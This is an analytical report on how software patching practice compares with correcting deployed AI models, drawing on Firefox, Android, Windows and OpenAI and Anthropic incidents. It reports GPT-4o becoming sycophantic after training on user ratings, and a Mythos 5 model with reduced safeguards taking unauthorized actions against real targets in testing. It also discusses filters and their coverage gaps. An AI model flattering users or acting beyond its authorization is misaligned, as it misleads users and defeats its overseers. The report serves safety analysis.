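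The longer wait for finished fixes is the most surprising result, because getting fixes to users sooner was a main attraction of the new schedule. Mozilla's testing process explains most of the wait. Each version spent six weeks in development, six being stabilized and six in public testing, and a new version started every six weeks. A fix finished halfway through development would reach ordinary users after the remaining three weeks of that stage and twelve weeks in the next two, a total of 105 days, which is close to the measured median of 104.

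Before the switch, Mozilla put many fixes into minor updates to versions people already had, and these fixes waited a median of only 25 days. Counting major and minor releases together, Mozilla released an update about every 40 days under the old schedule and every 42 under the new one. The switch gave users new versions more often, but it ended much of the regular patching of old ones. The six-week versions did deliver fixes sooner than the old major releases had, and the wait became much more predictable.

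Firefox contributors didn't always notice the delay. Earlier work by the same group found that 98% of finished fixes and features missed at least one six-week release. Yet 14 of the 25 Firefox contributors who answered the survey thought about 90% made it into the next possible release.

Some of the delay was time spent on testing. *On Rapid Releases and Software Testing* (Mäntylä, Khomh and colleagues, 2013) analyzed 312,502 runs of 1,547 Firefox tests. According to da Costa and colleagues, it found that the testing workload grew after the switch to rapid releases. In an emergency, Mozilla can also release a fix without waiting for the next scheduled release. It released one in under 21 hours after one Pwn2Own, an annual contest in which hackers attack well-known software, and Mozilla (2025) describes a similarly rapid response at the 2025 contest in Berlin.

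### Maintaining an old version beside the new one

Companies and schools often test a browser before installing it on thousands of machines, and many couldn't repeat those tests every six weeks. In January 2012, Mozilla designated Firefox 10 an extended support release, which it would maintain for about a year without adding features. It did this by backporting, which means applying a fix written for a newer version to an older one. Mozilla limited these updates almost entirely to serious security flaws. It gives the extended version away and pays for the extra work itself.

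Mozilla ended support for Firefox 10 on a schedule. It released the next extended version, Firefox 17, on 20 November 2012, and issued its last update to version 10 on 8 January 2013. Only version 17 got an update in the next round, on 19 February, so organizations had three months to move to it.

Keeping a slow-moving version saved Mozilla little security work. Clark and colleagues counted 465 disclosed vulnerabilities that affected the fast versions while the two tracks ran side by side. Of these, 420 (about 90%) also affected the extended versions, so Mozilla had to deal with them in both.

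Fixing the same flaw in a second version usually took little work, because the two versions still shared most of their code. On 7 March 2013, Mozilla released unscheduled updates for both Firefox 19 and the extended-support version, Firefox 17. The Firefox 17 update added four lines of code and removed four. Most of the other updates to extended-support versions added fewer than 3,000 lines, compared with an average of 290,000 for a regular six-week release.

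### Whether old code gets safer

Maintaining an old version gets easier over time if its flaws run out. Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Milk or Wine*, tested whether this happens in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first. They traced 140 vulnerabilities reported over seven and a half years and found that 87 were already in the code at the start of that period. People reported 58 of these old flaws in the first half of the period and 28 in the second. Based on a statistical model fitted to the dates, the estimated rate fell from one every 20 days at the start to one every 42 days at the end.

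Progress was slow. Half of the old flaws that people eventually reported took at least 2.6 years to find, and the model implied that about a third were still undiscovered after seven and a half years. Ozment and Schechter couldn't measure how hard people were looking, so reports may have fallen partly because people lost interest in searching.

Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* had reached a gloomier conclusion. He could not rule out that people keep finding flaws in a piece of software at a constant rate for years. If they do, patching those flaws does little to improve the software. Three of the four operating systems he examined showed no convincing decline in the rate of discovery. His database didn't reliably record when each flaw had first appeared, which is why Ozment and Schechter went through the code history by hand. They chose a system with unusually careful developers,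 so their result is something like a best case.

In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD data to 2020, added 1,630 Firefox vulnerabilities from 2011 onward, and concluded that both programs had become more secure. They also found that developers were not necessarily writing safer code, so the improvement seems to come from removing old flaws. Half of the Firefox vulnerabilities remained unpatched for more than 308 days after the release that introduced them, long enough for about seven major releases. Frequent releases don't remove flaws by themselves, because each version inherits most of its code from the last.

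Older code can also be easier to attack. In a 2010 paper, Clark and other colleagues described a fairly long "honeymoon" between the release of new software and the disclosure of its first vulnerability, after which disclosures speed up. They suggested that attackers need time to learn how unfamiliar code works. *Moving Targets* applies this idea to Firefox, where Mozilla might replace a piece of code before attackers understood it. About a tenth of the code changed with every six-week version, yet on average only about 3% of the vulnerabilities affecting a version were in its new code and became known while that version was current.

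*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) concludes that if a component will be obsolete before attackers discover its flaws, finding and patching them has no benefit, and a patch can even do harm by showing attackers where to look.

I would not lean too heavily on the honeymoon.

The evidence covers only disclosed flaws, and attackers keep some to themselves. After Firefox switched to faster releases, disclosures rose from 22 to 30 per six weeks. Clark and colleagues don't consider this a substantial increase, and it could be chance, since single periods ranged from 0 to 76. Still, the data are stronger evidence that faster releases did no obvious damage to Firefox's security than that they improved it.

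### What carries over to AI models

Backporting, or applying a fix to an older version, is the software patching practice that transfers least well to AI models. Mozilla could repair an old version of Firefox by changing eight lines because the old and new versions had the same or similar lines. Retraining changes a model far more broadly. Unless two models came from the same initial training, the developer often can't copy the change from one to the other, because the same weights do different jobs in each. The developer can reuse the training examples and tests, but has to retrain and check each model separately.

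That makes long service lives more expensive to support for AI models than for software. At the earlier hypothetical price of $300,000 per repair, fixing the same fault in six models in service at once would cost up to $1.8 million. A software company would pay the full price once and much less for each backport.

The pattern with hard bugs in Firefox probably applies to AI models too, and more strongly. Mozilla's developers fixed easy bugs immediately and postponed difficult ones to later versions. Few faults in a model's behavior are easy to fix by retraining, so an AI developer on a two-month schedule has reason to postpone most of them. A finished fix may also miss the next model. A Firefox fix typically waited two and a half release cycles, because the next versions were already in testing when a developer finished the fix. A model weeks from release is in much the same position as those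 versions.

AI developers have a large advantage in delivering fixes because their customers don't have to install anything to get a corrected model. But customers who request a fixed snapshot get no equivalent of the minor updates that used to bring Firefox fixes in 25 days.

Disclosure deadlines would need adjusting. A 90-day deadline set on the day Claude Fable 5 or 5.1 was released would have expired after the model's successor came out. The developer could then point to the new model, and publication would mainly endanger people still using the old one. A 30-day deadline would put pressure on the developer while most people were still paying attention to the model, though it might leave too little time for retraining.

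AI developers may also face less pressure from other vendors to fix faults. Attackers can find the flaw that a software patch fixes by comparing the code before and after. When an AI developer retrains a model that it keeps on its own computers, outsiders can't make that comparison, so the repair doesn't force rivals with the same fault to act. Customers can still compare how rival models behave, but they would have to discover that two models share a fault and then notice when each developer fixed it.

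OpenBSD became safer because its developers kept removing the flaws that people found. A model snapshot's weights don't change, so its flaws remain, and users and attackers learn more about them the longer the snapshot stays in service. Filters and other external safeguards can block some of these flaws without fixing the model.

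## Phones, computers and connected devices after updates end

A phone that no longer gets updates keeps working while attackers keep learning about its flaws, and a model snapshot that never changes has much the same problem. The phone's maker has little reason to fix them, because it earned most of its money from the phone at the sale and each further update costs money.

In 2018 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, gave three reasons why so many phones lack important fixes. Some makers never issue a fix. Others issue it late, because several companies have to develop, test and deliver it together. And some users don't install a fix that is available. Laws or competition might correct the first two problems, but they wouldn't help users who ignore updates.

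### Android phones without fixes

Google writes the Android operating system, but most phone makers adapt each version to their own devices, and mobile networks sometimes test it before customers get it. *Security Metrics for the Android Ecosystem* (Thomas, Beresford and Rice, 2015) measured how well this process delivered updates. A research app that volunteers had installed on 20,400 devices recorded which version of Android each one ran from day to day. The researchers compared those versions with a list of 11 critical flaws that affected Android devices from every maker.

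Between July 2011 and July 2015, an average of 87.7% of devices had at least one of these flaws after it became known. That figure leaves out devices that might have received a backported fix. The average device got 1.26 updates a year.

Thomas and his co-authors also gave each maker a score out of ten:

score = 4*f* + 3*u* + 3 × 2 / (1 + *e*^*m*)

Here *f* is the share of devices free from known critical flaws, *u* is the share running the newest version of Android that their maker has shipped on any device, and *m* is the average number of known flaws that the maker hasn't fixed on any of its devices. The last term is worth three points when *m* is zero and falls toward zero as *m* grows.

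For Android as a whole, *f* was 0.123, *u* was 0.052 and *m* was 0.53. The three terms come to 0.49, 0.16 and 2.22, for a score of 2.87. More than three quarters of that comes from the last term, so most of the known flaws had already been fixed on at least one Android device, although most people's devices didn't have the fixes.

Google's Nexus devices, which got updates directly from Google, scored 5.17, while all other devices together scored 2.70. The two groups had almost the same *m*, so the gap came from how updates were delivered. About 39% of Nexus devices were free from known flaws, compared with 10% of the others. The Galaxy Nexus phone received 49 different versions of Android during the study, while one model of the HTC Desire HD received only one update, in early 2012.

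A device with a known flaw has not necessarily been attacked, and volunteers for a research project may not be typical. To check how typical their sample was, Thomas and colleagues compared it with phones at a large British company, which ran newer software versions, and with web traffic from Rwanda, which showed older ones. Google's own counts suggested that the sample leaned toward newer versions, so phones in general were probably a little less secure than the sample indicated.

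Sharma (2026), in *Android 17 is barely making a dent*, reports that 43.6% of active Android devices in October 2026 were running Android 13 (released in 2022) or an older version. Only 1% were running Android 17, four months after its release. These more recent percentages aren't comparable with the 87.7%, because a maker can backport security fixes to an old version of Android.

*Vulnerability, Where Art Thou?* (2024) found that phone makers take 52 days to supply an update for half of the affected models after a chip maker publishes a flaw in its chips. By comparison, 96% of flaws in Chrome have a fix on the day they become public. The study attributes the delay to the chain of companies between the chip and the phone, which browsers don't have.

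That can't be the whole explanation, because Google is slow even with its own phones. *Aftershock* (2026) followed fixes for the Linux kernel, the core of Android, until they reached Google's Pixel phones. Among the fixes that arrived, the median took 181 days, or about 150 counted from when the flaw became public. Most of that time passed after the fix was already in the version of the kernel that Google maintains for all Android devices.

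### Which devices makers support, and what buyers can find out

The FTC questioned eight phone makers, including Apple, Google and Samsung, for its 2018 report *Mobile Security Updates*. Devices received security updates for anywhere from no time at all to many years, and the period varied widely even between devices that cost the same or came from the same company.

The makers' choices followed their commercial interest. All eight concentrated their support on newer products, and several favored their more expensive and popular ones, according to the National Law Review's summary of the report. The formula for a developer's decision predicts this pattern, because a fix is worth more when many people will keep using the product.

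Buyers could press makers for longer support by choosing phones that offer it, but they would need to know how long support lasts. Thomas and colleagues compared Android security to a "market for lemons", where sellers know which goods are bad but buyers can't tell. In such a market, a maker that spends more on updates can't easily charge for them.

FTC staff later tested how much buyers can learn about other connected products. For *Smart Device Makers' Failure to Provide Updates May Leave You Smarting* (2024), they looked up 184 products in 64 categories, from phones and hearing aids to door locks and baby monitors. They allowed three minutes on each product's web page and another three on Google.

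The staff found no support period or end date on 163 of the 184 product pages (89%). Their Google searches failed for 124 products. The other 60 included 43 whose own pages had no answer, so both methods failed for 120 products (65%). A buyer might have found more by reading manuals or warranties, which the staff didn't open. But some of the information on the pages was also wrong. One maker advertised "lifetime" support for a device whose security updates had stopped in 2021, according to another part of its website.

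### When users don't install the fix

Android users installed updates fairly quickly once they were available. Half of the devices of a particular model had a new version within 30 days of its first appearance on that model, while Android versions in general took 350 days to reach half of all devices. Thomas and colleagues concluded from this difference that the main bottleneck was the manufacturers, not the users. Still, a new version took 324 days to reach 95% of a model's devices, which gives attackers a long time to find those that have not been updated.

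The WannaCry attack of May 2017 shows how much harm can occur in that interval. WannaCry was ransomware, a program that locks a computer's files and demands money to release them, and it spread between Windows computers without anybody clicking on anything. It exploited a flaw that the US National Security Agency had discovered and kept secret for its own use. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017. A group called the Shadow Brokers published the agency's attack code a month later, and WannaCry struck on 12 May, 59 days after the patch. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries.

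The security company Kaspersky found that about 98% of the computers it could see infected in the 2017 WannaCry attack were running Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported and had patched. Many early reports blamed Windows XP, which Microsoft had stopped supporting in 2014, but XP computers made up a negligible share of infections, partly because the attack tended to crash them before it could spread.

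In England, the attack disrupted about a third of hospital trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals. Britain's National Audit Office found that most of the infected health service computers were running a supported version of Windows 7 without the patch. In March and again in April, the health service's technology body had sent warnings to install it.

WannaCry therefore spread mostly because people had not installed a fix, and a longer support period would have prevented little of it. Organizations often have reason to delay updates, which can break other software they depend on.

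Microsoft's treatment of Windows XP also shows how the incentive to fix a product can return after support ends. Microsoft had already written an XP patch for customers who paid for extended support, and it gave the patch to everyone within a day or so of the 2017 WannaCry attack. It had ended general support for XP three years earlier, but the flaw was now front-page news, and leaving it unfixed would have hurt the company.

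### Windows 10 after the end of support

Microsoft ended normal support for Windows 10 on 14 October 2025. Computers running it still work, but Trebilcock and Morgan explain in *Windows 10 is now ending security support in October 2027* that these computers get no more security updates unless their owners take action. Many owners can't install Windows 11 because it needs a particular kind of security chip and a fairly recent processor, so they would have to buy a new computer.

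Owners who want to stay on Windows 10 can enroll in Extended Security Updates. Microsoft offers the program to consumers free if they sync their PC settings to its servers, for 1,000 points in its rewards scheme, or for a single payment of $30. Users in the EU need only a Microsoft account to get the updates free, according to Windows Latest (2025). Organizations pay $61 per device for the first year and can renew for up to three years in total, according to Windows Report's *Windows 10 Extended Security Updates (ESU)*. The price doubles every year, so three years of updates for one computer cost $427.

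The Windows 10 extended security updates program for consumers was supposed to last one year. In June 2026, during a shortage of memory chips, Microsoft moved its end from October 2026 to 12 October 2027, as Bowden (2026) reports in *Microsoft extends Windows 10 extended security updates program amid RAMpocalypse*.

Estimates of how many people stayed on Windows 10 differ widely, but even by the lower one, about one in six Windows PCs still ran it nine months after normal support ended. *Windows 10 still powers 1 in 6 PCs* (Hale, 2026) gives 16.9% of Windows PCs for July 2026. StatCounter, which counts visits to websites, put Windows 10 at 30.14% in August, slightly more than in July (DoNews, *Win11以68.6%份额居首，Win10回升至30.14%*, 2026). The two counts probably cover different mixes of home and office computers. *Windows 10 fällt auf historisches Tief* (WinFuture, 2026) reports that Windows 10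 then fell to a record low in September.

Some Windows 10 computers are enrolled in a program that still provides fixes, so not all of them are unprotected. The others accumulate more unfixed flaws every month. In September 2026, Microsoft fixed 966 flaws across its products, two of which attackers were already using. Bissett (2026) points out in *Microsoft Moved the Windows 10 Deadline in a Footnote* that a Windows 10 computer outside the program got none of those fixes. By July, the average Windows 10 device already had about three times as many unfixed flaws as the average Windows 11 device, according to Hale.

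Price seems to influence whether people upgrade. In October 2026, as the first year of paid updates ran out, Hale (2026), in *Users are finally switching over to Windows 11*, attributed the new wave of upgrades mainly to the rising cost of staying on the old version. Free updates from Microsoft protect the people who stay, but they remove a reason to upgrade, and each extension makes the next deadline less believable. Ending updates would probably persuade more people to upgrade, but it would leave the rest vulnerable to attack.

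### Did laws lengthen support?

Since 29 April 2024, companies that sell connected consumer products in Britain have had to publish the minimum period for which they will supply security updates. The law doesn't require the period to be any particular length, so a company can comply by announcing a very short one.

The British rule got at least one reluctant company, Apple, to commit to a minimum support period. Apple had long supported its phones without promising for how long, but it committed to at least five years from the date the iPhone 15 Pro Max first went on sale. It usually supports iPhones for longer than that, so buyers gained a guarantee but probably no extra updates. There is also little sign that the rule improved information elsewhere. FTC staff surveyed product pages in September and October 2024, about five months after the rule took effect, and found that nearly nine in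 ten still gave no support period.

The EU went further with phones and tablets. Under rules that have applied since 20 June 2025, a maker has to keep operating system updates available for free for five years after it stops selling a model. If a phone is on sale for two years, the earliest buyers are covered for seven years. Security updates have to reach users within four months of their release for the underlying operating system. But the duty covers updates the maker provides, and the text doesn't clearly oblige a maker to provide any. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will extend support duties to most other connected products.

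Phone makers lengthened their promises over the same years, which makes it hard to tell what the law achieved.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2021 | Google promises five years of security updates for the Pixel 6 |
| February 2022 | Samsung promises five years for its leading phones |
| June 2023 | The European Commission adopts the phone rules |
| October 2023 | Google promises seven years for the Pixel 8 |
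| January 2024 | Samsung promises seven years for the Galaxy S24 |
| April 2024 | The British disclosure rule takes effect |
| October 2024 | Samsung promises six years for the cheap Galaxy A16 |
| June 2025 | The EU phone rules take effect |

Competition played a part. Samsung matched Google's update promises twice, each time within about four months. Both companies also made their promises in countries where no such law applied, and included new versions of Android as well as security fixes. They advertised the number of years, which would make little sense if buyers didn't care.

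The EU law could still have prompted the seven-year promises. The Commission was already working on a five-year requirement in 2021, and both promises came after it had adopted the final rules. Phone makers plan their products years ahead and would have expected the requirement. The rules also require about seven years of updates from launch for a phone that stays on sale for two years.

Cheap phones are a better test of the EU law's effect, because their buyers give less attention to support and the makers the FTC questioned tended to favor expensive models. Samsung's six-year promise for the Galaxy A16 came eight months before the EU deadline. Competition among expensive phones would not have required that promise, so the law probably had more influence there. A firmer answer would require comparing similar cheap phones sold inside and outside the EU.

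So far, these are mostly promises, because the first seven-year support periods don't end until 2030 and 2031. A long support period also doesn't guarantee quick fixes. Google promises more years of support than almost any other maker, but *Aftershock* found that kernel fixes typically took half a year to reach Google's phones.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

A developer can withdraw a hosted model everywhere on one day, which nobody can do with old phones, Windows 10 computers or downloaded models. The danger to Windows 10 users starts to grow when support ends, whereas the faults of a model Anthropic has retired can no longer harm anyone through Anthropic's service.

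If Microsoft had been running all those Windows 7 computers itself, it could have protected them all from WannaCry at once, whether or not anyone read the warnings. An AI developer that runs its own models can do this with a filter, and it has more reason to protect an old model than a phone maker has to protect an old phone, because it still earns money from the model.

AI customers are worse off than phone owners in one respect. When Samsung promises seven years of security updates for a phone, it commits to fixing security flaws found during that time. Anthropic says it won't retire Claude Fable 5 before June 2027, which lets customers plan around that date but doesn't commit the company to fixing faults discovered before then.

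## Ways to correct a model already in use

Anthropic has not promised to fix faults found in Claude Fable 5 while it remains in service, but it has several ways to do so, at very different costs. The cheapest is to edit the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, and the most expensive is usually to withdraw the model. Whether a fault is worth fixing can therefore depend on whether a cheap method works well enough.

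| Fix | Speed | Main cost | Who gets it | Side effects | Carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the system prompt | Hours | Very little | Users of the developer's own app | May change unrelated answers, but easy to undo | Low, since models respond differently to the same wording |
| Return to an earlier snapshot | About a day | Improvements made since then | Users of the app and of aliases | Brings back any faults the update had fixed | None |
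| Add or adjust an external safeguard | Days to weeks | Building it, then running it on every request | Everyone whose requests pass through it | Blocks some harmless requests | High |
| Send sensitive conversations to another model | Weeks | More computing per answer | Users of the app | Users lose the model they chose | High, as long as a safer model is available |
| Train the model further | Weeks to months | Experts, chips and testing | Users of the app and of aliases | Can change behavior in unexpected ways | High for examples and tests, low for the weights |
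| Withdraw the model | At once, or after months of notice | Lost revenue and customers | Everyone, if the weights never left the developer | Breaks products built on the model | None |

These rankings are rough. For example, adjusting an existing filter can be much quicker than building one, and an app that uses aliases gets some fixes that an app using snapshots doesn't.

### The GPT-4o rollback

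OpenAI used the two cheapest fixes in April 2025, after an update made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

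The fault came from further training. In the last stage of that training, the model writes answers to sample requests and is trained to favor those that score highly on several reward signals. OpenAI had prepared separate changes to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the new signal probably made the problem worse.

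OpenAI's automated tests before release looked fine, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had not added a test for it to their pre-release checks. The company trusted the users' reactions over the experts' unease, and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was a poor check for sycophancy because it largely measured whether people liked the answers, which was what the new reward signal had encouraged.

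| Day | Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
| 1 | Friday 25 April | Finished releasing it |
| 3 | Sunday 27 April | Concluded that the behavior was unacceptable and edited the system prompt late that night |
| 4 | Monday 28 April | Began returning ChatGPT to the previous version |
| 5 | Tuesday 29 April | Finished the rollback, which took about 24 hours, and published a first explanation |
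| 8 | Friday 2 May | Published a fuller account |

OpenAI edited the prompt to reduce the harm while it prepared the rollback. The rollback was possible because the fault was only days old and the previous version still existed, but it also removed the useful parts of the update. If a model has had a fault since its launch, it has no better snapshot to return to, and the developer would have to bring back an older model.

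Returning to the earlier version didn't solve sycophancy in general, and OpenAI said it would keep working on its training methods and system prompts. Changes to the release process were the parts of its response most likely to help later models. OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests and promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even if users in a trial liked the model.

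This fault was easy to repair quickly because hundreds of millions of people were using the model, many of them could see the fault, and a fix was available. A fault that appears once in 100,000 uses would probably not have been clear by Sunday.

### Which customers a fix reaches

The Sunday night edit applied to ChatGPT, where OpenAI writes the system prompt. Businesses that call a model through the API write their own system prompts, so a change to ChatGPT's instructions doesn't affect their users. Businesses that use a fixed snapshot don't receive changes to the weights either.

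GPT-4o's API customers could choose between a dated snapshot and an alias for a version that OpenAI could update. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that from March 2025 OpenAI offered the version then used in ChatGPT under the alias "chatgpt-4o-latest". OpenAI planned to release that version's improvements as a dated snapshot too, but the most recent snapshot is still the one from November 2024.

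If OpenAI updated the alias along with ChatGPT in April, customers using the alias got the sycophantic weights and then the rollback, but not the prompt edit in between. Customers on the November snapshot got none of these changes. They were better off that week, but they would also have missed the update if it had been a real improvement.

A developer can offer a repaired model as a new snapshot, but customers have to test it and switch to it, much as organizations had to install Microsoft's patch to be protected from WannaCry. Customers with the most complicated products have the most testing to do and may switch last. The developer can also warn customers and suggest wording for their system prompts, but this too depends on customers acting.

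Withdrawing a hosted model protects everyone if the developer withdraws it from every channel. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 but made no change to the API at that time. Full withdrawal also takes away everything the model did well, so a developer has little reason to withdraw a model completely unless it has a severe fault that no less drastic measure can contain.

### Why filters can outlast models

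A developer can add an external safeguard for customers on fixed snapshots without altering the model they chose. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes classifiers, which are separate Claude models prompted or specially trained to detect particular violations of the company's rules. Some run on requests and answers in real time and can block an answer before the customer receives it.

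Because a classifier works on text, not on the weights of the model it protects, the developer can often keep using it when a new model replaces that one. The developer may need to adjust it if the new model can do more dangerous things or if attackers find new ways to disguise requests.

Anthropic has used classifiers to make two products from one model. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's document of that name. Fable 5 has broader classifier coverage and is open to the public, while Mythos 5 is available by invitation.

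Short product lives make this kind of protection more attractive. In the earlier hypothetical example, a perfect repair to one short-lived model was worth $168,000 to the developer and cost $300,000. Suppose a filter costs the same and prevents only half the harm, but also works on the next two models, which would otherwise have the same fault. It is worth $84,000 on the current model and $144,000 on each successor, a total of $372,000. The filter is therefore worth building, whereas the repair would be worth its cost only if it also carried over to later models.

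A filter also adds running costs, whereas a retrained model costs about the same to run as before. The three models in this example would handle 3.72 billion requests after the filter was ready. If checking each request cost two thousandths of a cent, the total would be about $74,000, enough to make the filter slightly unprofitable. Developers can reduce this cost by using a smaller classifier, though it may make more mistakes.

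Filters also work much better on some faults than on others. Instructions for making a biological weapon are dangerous whoever wrote them, so a classifier can look for specific content. A false claim that a model has finished a task looks like a true one, so a classifier could catch it only by checking the record of what the model did. Flattery is similarly hard to detect because the same praise may be deserved in one conversation and not in another. If developers favor filters because models are short-lived, they may leave more faults like false claims and flattery uncorrected.

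The underlying behavior also remains in the weights and can appear whenever someone runs the model without the filter. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company gives outside evaluators, and some partners, models with reduced cyber safeguards. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 in this condition, deliberately connected to the internet, and the model took a series of unauthorized actions against real targets. The public version might not have done the same, but the result shows that its safety depends partly on the filters.

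### The eleven-month gap at Anthropic

Developers have to connect a filter to every model and every way people can reach it. Anthropic disclosed in a risk report published on 14 August 2026 that it had failed to do this for almost a year. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) gives the report's details.

Anthropic first released models protected by classifiers against biological weapons in May 2025. Until April 2026, these classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and judge their answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access to the platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors' checks could not have stopped even the less capable attackers Anthropic worries about.

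The cause was a setting meant for internal use. It turned off the blocking and also the logging of suspicious conversations, so nobody at Anthropic received reports that might have revealed the mistake.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything people had written on the platforms during those months. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to provoke harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the exercises chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

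The company was more worried that the discovery suggested "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agrees that this is the right concern and adds that such mistakes often last a long time and affect a great many conversations.

Frequent releases did not reveal the gap, which persisted through Anthropic's launches of Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 during those eleven months. Filters are worth investing in because they carry over from one model to the next, but gaps in their coverage carry over too. More models and channels also mean more routes to check, so a developer that relies on filters needs to test them on each route, not just on the newest model.

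### Sending sensitive conversations to another model

A developer can also protect people who use an old model by having a safer one answer the riskiest messages. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025), OpenAI announced that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the person had selected. Reasoning models work through a problem before answering. OpenAI's tests had found that its reasoning models applied safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate.

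By the end of the month, OpenAI was testing the system. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that ChatGPT selected a model separately for each message and that any switch was temporary. ChatGPT would identify the active model if asked.

Routing sensitive messages to a newer model is the closest that AI developers have come to backporting. It let OpenAI give GPT-4o users some of the benefit of a newer model's safety training without retraining GPT-4o. Each time OpenAI releases a better model, it can point the router to that model. However, the router only helps people in the app, and only if it detects that a message is sensitive.

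Many GPT-4o users objected to the switching. The Decoder reported that questions about the model's persona or awareness also triggered it, and that critics found OpenAI patronizing and not open enough about when it switched models. These objections became part of a wider campaign to keep GPT-4o, from which Wu collected 61,846 posts. People who had deliberately stayed with an old model were the most likely to notice and resent being moved.

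Reasoning models also need more computing for each answer. In December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically using a reasoning model to answer harder questions from free users and subscribers to its cheap Go plan. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* attributes the decision to expense. Sensitive conversations are much less common than hard questions, so sending only those to a reasoning model should cost far less.

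OpenAI has since added other safeguards of this kind with milder side effects. One of them, called safety summaries, helps ChatGPT recognize risks that become clear only over time. OpenAI found that in everyday conversations, users had no meaningful preference between answers with and without the summaries.

### Training a model that is already in service

OpenAI has also retrained a leading model while people were using it. On 3 October 2025, it updated ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5, to improve its responses to people in mental distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that more than 170 clinicians helped by writing ideal answers, rating the model's responses and advising on the approach.

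OpenAI compared the new version with the one it had released on 15 August. It estimated how often each fell short of its guidelines in real use, and also scored both on sets of more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations:

| Area | Fall in failing responses in real use | Test score before | Test score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related symptoms | 65% | 27% | 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 77% | 91% |
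| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | About 80% | 50% | 97% |

The test scores probably overstate how well the repair worked, because OpenAI measured success with the same guidelines it had used to teach the model. Clinicians judged that the new GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o, a smaller but still substantial improvement, though over a different model. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. The fall in self-harm failures reflects both the retraining and other safeguards that OpenAI introduced in the same period.

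The repair reached ChatGPT 57 days after GPT-5's release and about 40 days before GPT-5.1 came out. OpenAI was already working on the problem at launch, so the repair took longer than 57 days in total. Recent Claude Opus releases have come about 60 days apart. At that pace, a similar repair would have been ready just before the next model came out.

OpenAI still had strong reasons to go ahead. It estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That would be 750,000 people a week, based on the 500 million weekly users it had reported in April. The potential harm was severe enough to justify a large expense, even for a model that would soon stop being the newest.

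Much of the work was also reusable. OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests for its future models, and the clinicians' guidelines and sample answers can help train those models.

Further training is more likely to cause side effects than a filter or a prompt edit, as the sycophantic GPT-4o update showed. A developer that hurriedly retrains a model to fix one fault could easily cause another.

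### Whether automation will make repairs cheaper

AI systems may soon do much of the work of designing corrections for models. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 that tried to reduce ten kinds of misbehavior in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and willingness to help with disguised harmful requests. For each kind, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tested them and shared the results. Each attempt trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single chip.

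The agents tried to close as much as possible of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one. On each safety test, the share they closed was

(*score* − *baseline*) / (1 − *baseline*)

so an improvement from 60% to 80% closed half the gap. The overall result was the geometric mean across three to five tests, which penalizes uneven progress. A method that closed 50%, 50% and 4% of the gap on three tests would get 22%, whereas an ordinary average would give it 35%. If a method failed to improve the model on any one test, it got zero. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

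The best methods reduced all ten kinds of misbehavior, including on a test the agents had never seen. They also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, which suggests that a developer could reuse a training method on a model's successor.

An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers paid human experts $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would therefore cost about $960, plus the chips for training. The agents' best methods beat the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven problems for which people had made proposals. The comparison favored the agents, because the people had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't improve it after seeing results, while the agents could pick the best of roughly 150 attempts.

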